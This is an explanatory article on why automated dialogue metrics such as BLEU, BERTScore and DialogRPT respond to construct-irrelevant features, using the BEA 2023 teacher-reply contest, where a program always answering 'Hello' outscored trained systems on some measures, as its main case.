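# Construct-Irrelevant Sensitivity in Automated Dialogue Metrics: Why a Constant "Hello" Can Outscore Real Systems

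## What dialogue metrics are supposed to measure

An automated dialogue metric is a program that gives a chatbot's reply a numerical score for quality. Researchers use these metrics to compare chatbots, to choose between versions of a model during training, and to rank contest entries. Some metrics respond strongly to things that have nothing to do with quality. In one 2023 experiment, a program that always answered "Hello" got the best score on two measures. Explaining what is wrong with such a score requires first establishing what it was supposed to measure. Psychologists who design examinations have worked on that question since the 1950s, and much of the vocabulary below comes from them.

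### Why a program does the scoring

The most obvious way to find out whether a reply is good is to ask people, but human evaluation is slow. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues developed *BLEU* (2002) for machine translation at IBM, where developers changed their systems daily and a human evaluation could take weeks or months. They offered the metric as an "automated understudy" for human judges. Dialogue researchers want automated metrics for the same reasons, and also because human ratings are inconsistent. According to *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (Mehri, Choi and colleagues, 2022), ratings of the same utterance often differ significantly, and one annotator's scores can shift with mood. An automated metric can also be run after every training step. Mehri and colleagues still consider human evaluation far more accurate, and want metrics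 to supplement it.

The scoring usually runs on recorded conversations. For example, *Assessing the efficacy of large language models in generating accurate teacher responses* (2023) describes the data for a 2023 contest in which chatbots played the part of a language teacher. The organisers started from 102 chatrooms in which teachers of English worked with their students. They cut out passages of at most 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), each ending with a turn written by the teacher. That human-written turn is the *reference reply*, and the turns before it are the *context*. A competing system gets the context and writes its own reply, which the metric scores.

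A *reference-based metric* scores a reply by its similarity to one or more reference replies. BLEU is the classic example. It counts n-grams, which are runs of *n* words in a row, usually for *n* from one to four. For each *n* it computes a precision $p_n$, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. The count has a cap, so that a candidate consisting of "the" seven times over, set against a reference that contains "the" twice, scores 2/7 on single words and not 7/7. BLEU then combines the precisions:

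$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} \tfrac{1}{4} \log p_n\right)$$

The factor *BP* penalizes brevity. It equals 1 when the candidate text is longer than the reference text and shrinks exponentially as the candidate gets shorter. The rest of the formula is a geometric mean of four precisions, so if any one of them is zero, the whole score is zero. Papineni and colleagues knew this and thought it harmless, because they computed BLEU over a whole test corpus, where a zero should almost never occur.

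### One context, many good replies

BLEU is based on the idea that a translation is better the closer it is to a professional translator's. This is a reasonable assumption for translation, because the source sentence determines most of what the translation has to say, but a conversation determines much less of what the next turn has to say.

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard illustration. Somebody asks John what he wants to do tonight, and John suggests a movie. In the reference reply, the first speaker hates movies and wants to do something active. The chatbot instead replies, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" That is a fine answer to John, but it shares no words with the reference, so every precision is zero and BLEU gives it 0, the same score as a string of random letters.

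*Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) gives another example, in which a caller reports a break-in to the emergency services. The reference reply asks when it happened. An operator could just as well ask whether anyone is hurt or whether the burglar is still in the house, or promise to send someone. These replies have different meanings, so a metric that compares meanings instead of words would not solve the problem.

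How bad the problem is depends on the conversation. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) contrasts asking who makes the best Caesar salad, which has many good answers, with asking how to make one, and argues that dialogues of the second kind escape the problem. That seems too optimistic, since a good cook might answer the second question with a recipe or by asking whether to include anchovies. Liu and colleagues also found that metrics did worse on technical-help conversations, which are highly task-bound, than on casual chat.

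### Checking a metric against people

Researchers usually test a metric by collecting a set of replies, having people rate them, running the metric on the same replies, and computing how well the two sets of scores agree. *AutoMetrics* (2025) describes correlation with human labels as the most widely used criterion in language processing. Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are both very common. Spearman's coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two rankings of the replies, one by metric score and one by human rating. It runs from +1 for identical order to −1 for reversed order. Kendall's coefficient is the share of reply pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. If people rank three replies A, B, C and the metric ranks them B, A, C, the rankings agree on two of the three pairs, so Kendall's coefficient is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, while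 Spearman's is 0.5.

Liu and colleagues asked 25 volunteers from a computer science department to rate replies from 1 to 5 for how well they suited the context, and dropped two whose ratings agreed poorly with everyone else's. Each volunteer saw 20 contexts from Twitter and 20 from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a collection of technical-support chats, with five replies to each. On Twitter, the Spearman correlations between metric scores and human ratings ranged from 0.12 for ROUGE, a word-overlap metric from summarization, to 0.36 for BLEU-2, the version of BLEU that compares sequences of at most two words. On Ubuntu, no metric's correlation differed significantly from zero. The ratings from two random halves of the volunteers correlated at about 0.95.

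With 100 replies per corpus, each coefficient is uncertain by roughly 0.2 in either direction, so the ranking of the metrics means little. That uncertainty is too small to explain the gap between 0.36 and 0.95. Disagreement about what makes a good reply can't explain it either, because these raters agreed.

Gupta and colleagues found that metrics agree better with human ratings when they have more reference replies to compare against. They paid crowdworkers to write four more replies to each context in a test set, and scored each chatbot reply against whichever reference it matched best. The Spearman correlation between BLEU-2 and human ratings rose from 0.025 to 0.208, and every other metric they tried improved too. This is good evidence that using a single reference is part of the problem, though adding more helped only modestly. Five references are still a tiny sample of the possible replies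 to a person reporting a burglary.

The other option is a *reference-free metric*, which scores a reply from the context alone, usually with a trained model. One example is the unreferenced half of RUBER, a metric described in *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) (NLG stands for natural language generation). It uses a neural network to score a reply given its context. For each context, the training procedure compares the scores of the true reply and a random one from another conversation, and adjusts the network until the true reply scores higher by a fixed margin. The metric needs no reference when in use, but the network has learned to tell real continuations from random ones, which isn't quite the same as telling good ones from bad.

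The newest reference-free metrics are *language-model judges*, large language models prompted to rate replies. They correlate with human ratings much better than the metrics of 2016 did. In *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026), a study of chatbots that adapt to a persona, their ratings tracked human ratings very closely. But *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) notes that the validity of such judges varies with the task and the property they rate.

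Older metrics have not disappeared. *MPCEval* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still has to argue against using BLEU and similar metrics for group conversations, repeating the old objection that several continuations can be equally valid.

### Construct validity

A correlation of 0.2 shows that something is wrong with a metric but gives little hint of what. The theory of testing is more useful here. Its central term is the *construct*, the quality that a measurement should capture, such as mathematical ability or how good a teacher's reply is. Constructs can't be observed directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) asked what evidence would justify reading a test score as a measure of a psychological attribute that has no single outside criterion. Dialogue quality also lacks such a criterion. In *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Braggaar,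 Liebrecht and colleagues (2023) reviewed 122 studies of chatbot evaluation and found a wide variety of constructs, often with no clear account of how the researchers had made them measurable.

The fullest statement of the theory is *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), by the psychologist Samuel Messick. He argues that validity is a property of how people interpret test scores, not of the test itself. So we can't ask whether BLEU is valid without specifying what we take its scores to mean. Evidence that a higher BLEU score means a better translation doesn't show that it also means a better reply to John.

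One of the two major threats Messick names is *construct-irrelevant variance*, which means that scores differ because of something other than the construct. If a mathematics test uses long word problems and a tight time limit, a fast reader gets a higher mark than a slow reader who knows the same mathematics. Messick calls the slow reader's problem construct-irrelevant difficulty. The opposite, construct-irrelevant easiness, arises when something extraneous lets a candidate do well without the skill, such as already knowing the passage in a reading test. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) adds the case of a candidate who copies an AI's answer.

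*Construct underrepresentation* means that a test leaves out part of what it should cover. For example, a mathematics test that covers only arithmetic gives little evidence of how well a pupil knows geometry.

Both have clear counterparts in dialogue, and Liu and colleagues have data on the first. They divided their Twitter replies by how far each differed in length from the reference reply. The average score on BLEU-1, which is based on single-word matches, was 0.17 where the difference was small and 0.10 where it was larger. Human ratings of the two groups were 2.66 and 2.57, a difference well within chance, so the metric changed with length without a matching change in perceived quality. The same study removed punctuation and very common words such as "the", which contribute little to what a reply means. The Spearman correlation of BLEU-2 with human ratings then fell from 0.36 to 0.20.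 A good part of the study's best result seems to have depended on punctuation and common words, though with 100 replies the size of the drop is uncertain.

Another of their examples shows underrepresentation. A Twitter user says they have never felt so sad and asks whether the other person really wants to hear the whole story. The reference reply is that the other person has all day. A competing reply was full of exclamation marks and happiness for the sad user. People rated it low, but metrics that compare word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words) rated it high, probably because both replies used the word "i" a lot and because "happy" lies close to "welcome" in the embedding. None of these metrics takes the context as an input. The quality of a reply depends mostly on whether it suits what came before, and a comparison with one reference can capture that only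 by luck.

Neither fault necessarily shows up as noise. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the theory of testing to text generation and separates random error, which averages out over repeated measurements, from systematic error, which does not. A larger test set reduces only random error. In the 2016 study, one embedding metric gave two chatbots average scores of 0.58 and 0.13 on the Ubuntu conversations, with margins of error of 0.003. The gap between the scores was far larger than the margins of error, yet the metric's correlation with human ratings on that corpus was −0.14, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

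People can disagree about what counts as irrelevant, as Messick admits. Skill in explaining mathematics should not affect scores on a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is a legitimate part of a test of something broader. Similarly, a friendly tone may be part of good teaching but irrelevant to a restaurant booking. Other features are clearly irrelevant. For example, putting a *speaker tag*, a label such as "teacher:", in front of a reply does not make it better teaching.

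### A reply that ignores the conversation

Correlation with human ratings may not reveal faults of this kind, because a metric can track quality across ordinary replies by responding to something that usually accompanies quality. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) distinguishes measuring a construct from merely correlating with it. One easy way to find out which a metric does is to give it a reply that no ordinary system would produce.

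A *constant reply* is the same text given in answer to every context. It is occasionally right, as when "Hello" answers someone who has just said hello. But over a whole test set, the program that produces it shows no skill, because nothing anyone says affects its output. There was early reason to suspect that metrics might overrate such a program. Gupta and colleagues warned in 2019 that scoring against a single reference may favour systems that give bland answers made of common words, such as "I don't know".

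With a reference-based metric, a constant reply's score changes from one context to the next only because the reference changes, so its average score measures how close the reply is to what people typically say. A reference-free metric takes the context as input and could in principle give a lower score to a reply that doesn't fit. If either kind of metric still gives a constant reply a high score, and a higher one than it gives systems that use the conversation, it is unclear what the metric has measured.

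## The experiment in which "Hello" beat trained systems

The program that always answered "Hello" comes from the contest for chatbot teachers mentioned above, the 2023 shared task at the Building Educational Applications (BEA) workshop. In a shared task, research teams build systems for the same problem and the organisers score them all in the same way. *The BEA 2023 Shared Task on Generating AI Teacher Responses* (Tack, Kochmar and colleagues, 2023) is the organisers' report on the contest, which they ran to find out how well language models could write a teacher's next turn in a real lesson.

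### The lessons

The lessons came from the collection described in *The Teacher-Student Chatroom Corpus* (Caines, Yannakoudakis and colleagues, 2020). Two experienced teachers of English gave one-to-one, hour-long lessons to eight students aged 12 to 40 in a plain online chatroom. The 102 lessons contain 13,552 turns, and the teachers wrote about 70% of the words. Because these two teachers wrote all the reference replies in the contest, a reference-based metric could only measure how closely a system matched the way they type.

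To make test items, the organisers treated every teacher turn as a possible reference reply and worked backwards from it, up to the 100-token limit set by the corpus's licence. They kept the 7,047 passages that had at least two turns and included both speakers.

In one passage printed in the paper, a student learning the verbs for charging a battery has just completed "plug it" with "in". The teacher's real next turn praises the answer and moves on to what you do when the battery is full. "Hello" would be a bizarre reply there, and it would suit very few of the other passages. A greeting fits only at the start of a lesson or after an interruption, and each lesson supplied about 69 passages on average, so "Hello" is probably a reasonable reply a few percent of the time at most.

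The passages overlapped. A short one could sit inside a longer one, and the reference reply of one could appear in the context of another. A system that trained on the longer passage would already have seen the answer to the shorter one. The organisers found 1,400 nests of this kind and at first kept one passage from each, preferring those in which the teacher was drawing an answer out of the student or helping them towards it. They picked 273 test passages from what remained and checked that no test reply appeared in the training data. They then put back the discarded passages that didn't conflict with the test set, bringing the training data to 3,052 passages, which they split at random into 2,747 for training and 305 for development. The training and development sets still overlapped with each other.

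### The scoring

The organisers chose two metrics because they were well known, easy to install and reproducible. They write that many alternatives were complicated to install.

BERTScore is a reference-based metric that uses a language model to turn each word into an embedding, then matches words in the reply with words in the reference by similarity. Precision measures how well each word in the reply matches a word in the reference, and recall measures how well each word in the reference matches a word in the reply. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

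DialogRPT is reference-free. It is a family of models from Microsoft, each of which reads the context and the reply and produces a number between 0 and 1. The contest used three of them:

- *updown* estimates how likely the reply is to get upvotes on Reddit.
- *human_vs_rand* estimates how likely it is to be relevant to this context.
- *human_vs_mach* estimates how likely it is that a human wrote it.

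Eight teams submitted entries in the final phase. A weighted combination gives a final DialogRPT score. The organisers ranked each entry on this score and on BERTScore F1, and averaged the two ranks. Only the three entries with the best average rank went to human raters, all of whom worked in education. The raters made 4,914 comparisons between pairs of replies, judging which was more likely to come from a teacher, which showed a better understanding of the student and which helped the student more.

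### Twelve programs on the same conversations

One of the eight teams, from the Universidad de la República in Montevideo, compared its own systems before submitting any (Baladón, Sastre and colleagues, 2023, *RETUYT-InCo at BEA 2023 Shared Task*). The organisers released the reference replies for the development and test passages only after the contest, so the team set aside 20% of the training data, roughly 550 passages, for an internal test.

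The experiment included ten systems, all built on open language models with between 762 million and 7 billion parameters. Most used a model fine-tuned on the lessons, usually with LoRA, which reduces computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Two used Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that already follows instructions, without further training. The "few-shot" systems also received three teacher replies from similar conversations. The "reflection" systems first wrote a sentence about their planned reply, such as what emotion it should show and whether it should be a question.

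The team then added two trivial programs. One always replies "Hello", chosen as a likely thing to say, and the other always replies "Cucumber", chosen as an unlikely one. The table lists all twelve programs in order of F1.

| Program | Precision | Recall | F1 | updown | human_vs_rand | human_vs_mach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, LoRA | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.847 | 0.473 | 0.642 | 0.965 |
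| OPT 2.7B, all weights trained | 0.847 | 0.842 | 0.844 | 0.474 | 0.673 | 0.981 |
| LLaMA 7B, LoRA, reflection and length | 0.850 | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.465 | 0.595 | 0.985 |
| Bloom 3B, LoRA | 0.840 | 0.838 | 0.838 | 0.495 | 0.912 | 0.985 |
| Alpaca, few-shot | 0.836 | 0.836 | 0.836 | 0.480 | 0.820 | 0.989 |
| OPT 2.7B, LoRA | 0.841 | 0.832 | 0.836 | 0.478 | 0.748 | 0.966 |
| Always "Hello" | 0.861 | 0.805 | 0.832 | 0.524 | 0.305 | 0.952 |
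| Alpaca | 0.832 | 0.829 | 0.830 | 0.489 | 0.841 | 0.986 |
| LLaMA 7B, LoRA, reflection | 0.808 | 0.840 | 0.823 | 0.463 | 0.881 | 0.995 |
| LLaMA 7B, LoRA, few-shot | 0.802 | 0.839 | 0.819 | 0.465 | 0.871 | 0.997 |
| Always "Cucumber" | 0.723 | 0.810 | 0.764 | 0.503 | 0.360 | 0.992 |
| DialoGPT, all weights trained | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.682 | 0.462 | 0.592 | 0.959 |

"Hello" had the best BERTScore precision of the twelve, 0.861, and the best updown score, 0.524. Its F1 of 0.832 was higher than that of four of the ten systems. But its recall was the second lowest, as expected for a single word compared with teacher turns that averaged about 11 tokens. It came last on human_vs_rand with 0.305, while the worst of the ten systems scored 0.592. It also came last on human_vs_mach, but that means less because all the scores were between 0.952 and 0.997.

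"Hello" led in precision by 0.007, and the paper gives no margins of error, so LLaMA might well have come first on a different sample of passages. The result would still be almost as strange, since "Hello" should be nowhere near the top. BERTScore values also tend to fall within a narrow range. In *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020), dialogue replies almost always scored above 0.75, so 0.861 does not mean that a reply is 86% right. The sample output on PyPI's *BERTScore* page implies that, with the language model Baladón and colleagues used, rescaling turns a raw F1 of about 0.83 into zero. "Hello" had almost exactly that F1, and the best of the ten systems scored only about 0.015 higher.

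The table also shows a pattern that the paper doesn't discuss. Among the nine systems other than DialoGPT, whose BERTScore figures look wrong for reasons given below, the four with the highest precision are also the four with the lowest human_vs_rand. The Spearman correlation between the two columns is −0.80 for these nine systems and −0.31 with DialoGPT included. "Hello" fits the pattern, since it has the highest precision of all and the lowest human_vs_rand.

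One possible reason is that fine-tuning taught some of the models to give short stock replies. *Assessing the efficacy of large language models in generating accurate teacher responses* reports that another team's fine-tuned models in the same contest seemed to have learned generic replies such as "thank you" and "okay". By the Montevideo team's count, about a third of the teachers' replies in the training data had 20 characters or fewer. If the same thing happened in Montevideo, systems were getting higher BERTScore precision for becoming more like the "Hello" program. Nine systems are too few to settle the matter, and Bloom, which the Montevideo team also fine-tuned, had the highest human_vs_rand.

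### What "Cucumber" did

In Baladón and colleagues' table, the "Cucumber" program had an updown score of 0.503, while Bloom, the best of the ten trained systems, had 0.495. "Cucumber" therefore beat every trained system on that measure, as "Hello" did. It also came third of twelve on human_vs_mach, with 0.992. It did poorly on BERTScore precision and F1, where it beat only DialoGPT. These results contradict the paper's statement that "Cucumber", as expected, consistently scored poorly.

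The "Cucumber" program is arguably the more informative of the two. "Hello" could score well because teachers do say hello and people like friendly greetings, but neither reason applies to "Cucumber". Replacing "Hello" with "Cucumber" lowered BERTScore precision by 0.138, so that score did at least respond to whether the word belonged in a chat. The same change lowered updown by only 0.021, so friendliness and sounding like a teacher had little to do with why both programs topped that column. The obvious similarity between the two replies is that each is one word long.

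The human_vs_rand column looks much better. Both constant replies score far below all ten systems, as a program that ignores the student should. Although the metric detects this main fault, it still scores "Cucumber" above "Hello", so there is little reason to think it makes fine distinctions well.

This may explain why the paper contradicts itself about DialogRPT, since its two claims are each true of a different part of the metric. In the results, the team notes that "Hello" came first on updown and suggests that both BERTScore and DialogRPT may fail to track human judgement. In the conclusions, they write that DialogRPT "correctly penalized such responses".

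### How far the result can be trusted

The team never submitted "Hello" to the contest. Tack and colleagues mention the finding in their results without saying that it came from the team's internal test, so a reader could easily mistake it for a leaderboard result. Readers also can't work out from the internal table where "Hello" would have placed, because it lacks the final DialogRPT score, which determined half of the ranking.

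The internal test also leaked. The team drew its validation passages from the overlapping training data, so its models had already trained on some of the text they had to produce. Baladón and colleagues acknowledge this, and kept the split because a cleaner one would have left much less training data. The leak can only have helped systems that learned from the data or borrowed examples from it, and "Hello" did neither. On BERTScore, at least, a clean split would probably have lowered the fine-tuned systems' scores and left the score for "Hello" unchanged.

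The settings are a bigger problem, because the team ran both metrics differently from the organisers. BERTScore uses a language model to produce its embeddings, and the team used roberta-large, while the contest used the smaller distilbert-base-uncased. DialogRPT requires the earlier turns to be joined into a single text. The organisers had not said how they would do this, so the team wrote the context out like a chat log. They had tried several ways and found that the choice strongly affected the scores.

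The size of the effect is visible in three systems that the team tested internally and also submitted to the contest's development phase.

| System | F1, internal | F1, contest | updown, internal | updown, contest | human_vs_rand, internal | human_vs_rand, contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, LoRA | 0.847 | 0.71 | 0.473 | 0.36 | 0.642 | 0.94 |
| Alpaca, few-shot | 0.836 | 0.68 | 0.480 | 0.37 | 0.820 | 0.95 |
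| DialoGPT | 0.682 | 0.68 | 0.462 | 0.35 | 0.592 | 0.92 |

All three systems lost about 0.11 on updown and gained between 0.13 and 0.33 on human_vs_rand. The different passages in the two tests can hardly account for changes this large. If "Hello" had also lost about 0.11 on updown, it would have scored about 0.41 in the contest, still ahead of these three. But the score of a one-word reply may not shift by the same amount as that of a full sentence, and nobody seems to have checked.

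DialoGPT's F1 stayed the same when the encoder changed, while the other two systems' scores dropped by about 0.14 and 0.16. Its precision and recall also match the contest figures to two decimals. The most likely explanation is that the BERTScore half of DialoGPT's internal row was computed with the contest's encoder and entered in the table by mistake. This is an inference that the paper doesn't discuss. If it is right, DialoGPT's true internal F1 was probably near 0.83, about level with "Hello", and "Hello" beat three or four of the ten systems on F1. "Cucumber" would then probably be last on both precision and F1. "Hello" would almost certainly keep the two first places that made it famous, since DialoGPT would need to gain more than 0.16 in precision to take one of them, and the updown column isn't affected.

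The unusual settings matter a great deal for deciding who deserved to win the contest, but rather less for deciding whether BERTScore is a safe measure of dialogue quality, because roberta-large is the official software's default for English. Anyone who installed the package in 2023 and scored English replies with the default settings would have used the same encoder as the Montevideo team. According to PyPI, scores vary with the settings, and users should report which ones they used.

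The evidence also lacks human ratings. Baladón and colleagues conclude that the metrics may not match human judgement, but nobody rated the replies in their internal test, and none of their contest entries reached the top three that the organisers sent to raters. Some of the ten systems may have been terrible, but it would be surprising if a program that says "Cucumber" taught English better than all ten.

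### The organisers' verdict

Tack and colleagues accepted the criticism of their own contest. They write that BERTScore and DialogRPT show "considerable sensitivity to construct-irrelevant variations", which in Messick's terms means that something other than good teaching affected the scores. They cite the "Hello" program and an entry whose score rose when its team put "teacher:" in front of every reply. The "teacher:" entry is the clearer evidence because the replies were otherwise identical. "Hello" differs from a real reply in many ways at once, so that experiment shows that the scores can be badly wrong but not which difference is responsible. The organisers also concluded that no existing automated metric could reward teaching skill, and that future contests should develop or adopt better ones.

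*CIKMar* (2024) presents an educational dialogue system and still ranks it against the 2023 entries primarily by BERTScore. DialogRPT returned the same score for every context when the system's developers ran it.

In *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment*, Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues (2025), two of whom had also organised the 2023 contest, call general dialogue metrics "insufficient" for tutoring systems. For the 2025 task, they instead had people label tutors' replies to students who had made mistakes in mathematics, for instance by whether the reply identified the mistake ("yes", "to some extent" or "no"). The competing teams built programs to predict those labels.

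They also published the score of a trivial program next to the best entries. The program gives every reply the most common label, which is "yes" for identifying mistakes. It was right 74% of the time on the test set, against 88% for the most accurate entry, which makes it look competent. But the contest's main measure was macro F1, the average of a separate F1 for each of the three labels, computed this time from right and wrong predictions. A program that always outputs "yes" gets zero for the other two labels, so its macro F1 was only 0.28, while the winner's was 0.72.

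## How BERTScore gives a one-word reply a high score

"Hello" came first on BERTScore precision partly because the formula requires only one good match for a one-word reply. The other reason is that language models represent words with vectors that make almost any two words look similar.

### From two texts to three numbers

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2020), in *BERTScore*, set out to fix a weakness of BLEU. Suppose the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars", because it only counts shared runs of words. BERTScore compares the meanings of words instead, in four steps:

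1. A language model, called the encoder, reads the reply and the reference separately. For each token it produces an embedding, also called a vector. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "charge" gets one vector in a sentence about batteries and another in a sentence about prices.
2. The program computes the cosine similarity between every token in the reply and every token in the reference. This is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
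3. It matches each token with the most similar token in the other text. This is known as greedy matching, because each token takes its best match even if other tokens have already taken it.
4. It averages the similarities of these best matches.

Researchers call such vectors "contextual" because each word's vector depends on the other words in the same text. BERTScore does not take the conversation as input, so the one-word reply "Hello" has no context and gets the same vector in every test item.

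Suppose the reply has $m$ tokens and the reference has $n$, and write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between token $i$ of the reply and token $j$ of the reference. Then:

$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j} s_{ij} \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{i} s_{ij} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision averages similarity over the tokens of the reply, and recall averages it over the tokens of the reference. Because "Hello" is a single token, its precision is its similarity to the reference token it most resembles.

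### "Hello" against "Yes, well done!"

Suppose the reference is a teacher's real reply, "Yes, well done!", which has five tokens including punctuation. One program answers "Hello" and another answers "That is right", which means much the same as the reference. The similarities below are invented, but they lie in the range BERTScore typically produces.

| | Yes | , | well | done | ! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
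| **Hello** | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| **That** | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| **is** | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| **right** | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

The best match for "Hello" is "Yes", so the reply's precision is 0.87. Each of the five reference tokens has to match "Hello", because the reply contains nothing else, so recall is the average of the top row, 0.81.

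In "That is right", the word "right" has a best match of 0.88, higher than that of "Hello". But precision averages the best matches of all three words, and "That" and "is" reach only 0.83 and 0.82, so the reply's precision is 0.843. These ordinary grammatical words give the sensible reply lower precision than "Hello". Its recall is higher, at 0.85, the average of the highest values in the five columns.

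F1 is supposed to stop a program from making up for terrible recall with excellent precision, because a harmonic mean normally stays close to the lower of its two inputs. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, for instance, F1 is only 0.18. But this works only when terrible recall is a low number. In the example, "Hello" has an F1 of 0.839, against 0.847 for "That is right". In the real experiment, the precision of "Hello" was 0.861 and its recall was 0.805, which gives an F1 of 0.832. The plain average of the two is 0.833, so using the harmonic mean lowered the score by only about 0.001.

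The original paper contained evidence that precision could be the weak component. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues scored the twelve systems in a 2015 image-captioning contest and compared the scores with how often people judged a system's captions at least as good as human ones. The correlation was 0.888 for recall, −0.105 for precision and 0.322 for F1. Twelve systems is a small sample, but the large gap between recall and precision is hard to attribute to chance.

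Precision did much better in translation than in captioning. For German to English, precision and recall both correlated almost perfectly with human judgement. A likely reason is that a translation has to cover everything in the source sentence, while a caption can be short, safe and accurate and still leave out most of the picture. Chatbot replies resemble captions in this respect.

Using recall alone would have put "Hello" near the bottom of the Montevideo table. But recall did not distinguish a plausible word from an absurd one, since "Cucumber" had a slightly higher recall than "Hello". Recall also favours long replies, because every extra word is another possible match for the words in the reference.

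### Which tokens take part

The worked example leaves out how the software handles the markers that encoders add to the start and end of each text. By default, the version of BERTScore in the string2string library, adapted from the official code, gives these two markers a weight of zero and every other token a weight of one. Punctuation therefore counts as much as any word, and a comma in the reply can raise precision if the teacher also used one.

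The markers don't count towards the averages, but words can still match them. *Source code for speechbrain.utils.bertscore* (de Langen, 2024) notes that the official version allows these matches, while the reimplementation it describes for a speech-processing toolkit blocks them by default. So in the official version, "Hello" can match a marker in the reference if no actual word is closer, and reference words can match the markers around "Hello".

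An old bug shows that the markers can affect the score. The release news on PyPI mentions a fix for empty replies, which had been getting a recall above zero. An empty reply contains no words, so the words in the reference were presumably matching its markers. It is unknown how much the markers contributed to the score for "Hello".

Greedy matching also lacks BLEU's cap on the credit for repeated words, so all five reference tokens above could match the same "Hello". Mander and Phillips warn that repeated tokens with similar embeddings can inflate the score.

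### Why unrelated words look alike

The invented similarity between "Hello" and "done" was as high as 0.78 because word vectors in language models don't point in all directions equally. If they did, two random words would have an average cosine similarity of zero. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found this unevenness by sampling random words from ELMo, BERT and GPT-2.

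The average similarity was above zero in every layer that took surrounding words into account. The vectors all lay within a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in most of the middle layers and close to 1 in the last layer.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, extended the work to RoBERTa, the family of models that BERTScore uses for English. They measured the similarity of 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles. The averages were 0.71 and 0.75 in the two most anisotropic layers of the 12-layer RoBERTa, compared with 0.13 for Word2Vec and 0.10 for GloVe, older embeddings that give each word one fixed vector.

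They also found that most of the effect comes from a few "rogue dimensions", positions in the list of numbers where every token has a large value, whatever it means. For example, the vectors (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are at right angles, so their similarity is 0. Changing only the first value of each to 3 gives (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), whose similarity is 9/10. In those two RoBERTa layers, a single dimension out of 768 contributed 73% and 66% of the average similarity.

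A constant contribution would only raise all the scores together, but the rogue dimensions also vary between tokens and affect which pairs are most similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top three rogue dimensions from RoBERTa's last layer, the new similarities explained only 30% of the variance in the old ones. They report that such dimensions correlate strongly with punctuation and with a token's position in the text, so a match between two words may partly reflect their positions. BERTScore takes its vectors from layer 17 of a larger, 24-layer RoBERTa, where the figures may differ.

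Greedy matching raises the scores further because it takes the best of several similarities that are already high. A longer reference gives "Hello" more chances of a good match, while each additional word in a real reply also needs a good match, or precision falls.

In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Why this BERTScore has a high precision?*, a user compared "who are you" with "look at the dogs" on the default English settings. The precision was 0.861, the same as the average for "Hello" in Montevideo, and the F1 was 0.875.

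### Rescaling the scores

The designers of BERTScore knew that its raw values were hard to read. *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note by three of them, puts the usual range with the large RoBERTa model at 0.85 to 0.95. Their remedy is a simple formula:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{x - b}{1 - b}$$

Here $x$ is the raw score and $b$ is a baseline, the average score for random pairs of sentences from the web. A rescaled score of 0 means two texts are about as similar as random sentences, and 1 means a perfect match. Precision, recall and F1 each have their own baseline.

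The baseline of about 0.83 given earlier for roberta-large comes from the sample output on PyPI, where rescaling changes a raw F1 of 0.959333 to 0.759045. Solving the formula for $b$ gives 0.831, and the precision and recall scores give almost the same value. The table applies these baselines to three of the programs from the Montevideo experiment.

| Program | F1, raw | F1, rescaled | Precision, rescaled | Recall, rescaled |
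|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, LoRA (best system) | 0.847 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Always "Hello" | 0.832 | 0.00 | 0.18 | −0.16 |
| Always "Cucumber" | 0.764 | −0.40 | −0.64 | −0.13 |

"Hello" is about as similar to the teachers' replies as one random web sentence is to another. Even the best chatbot had a rescaled score below 0.1, on a scale where 0 is the level of random sentences and 1 is a perfect match. Plain Alpaca and two of the LLaMA versions, with raw scores between 0.819 and 0.830, fell below 0. For comparison, *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines* gives an average of 0.58 for a set of German-to-English translations.

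So "Hello" did well mainly because the chatbots scored so low. By this measure, hardly any of their replies resembled what the teachers wrote. The replies weren't necessarily bad, but the contest's scores fell in a range where BERTScore gives very little information about quality, and differences in length or typing style can easily decide the ranking.

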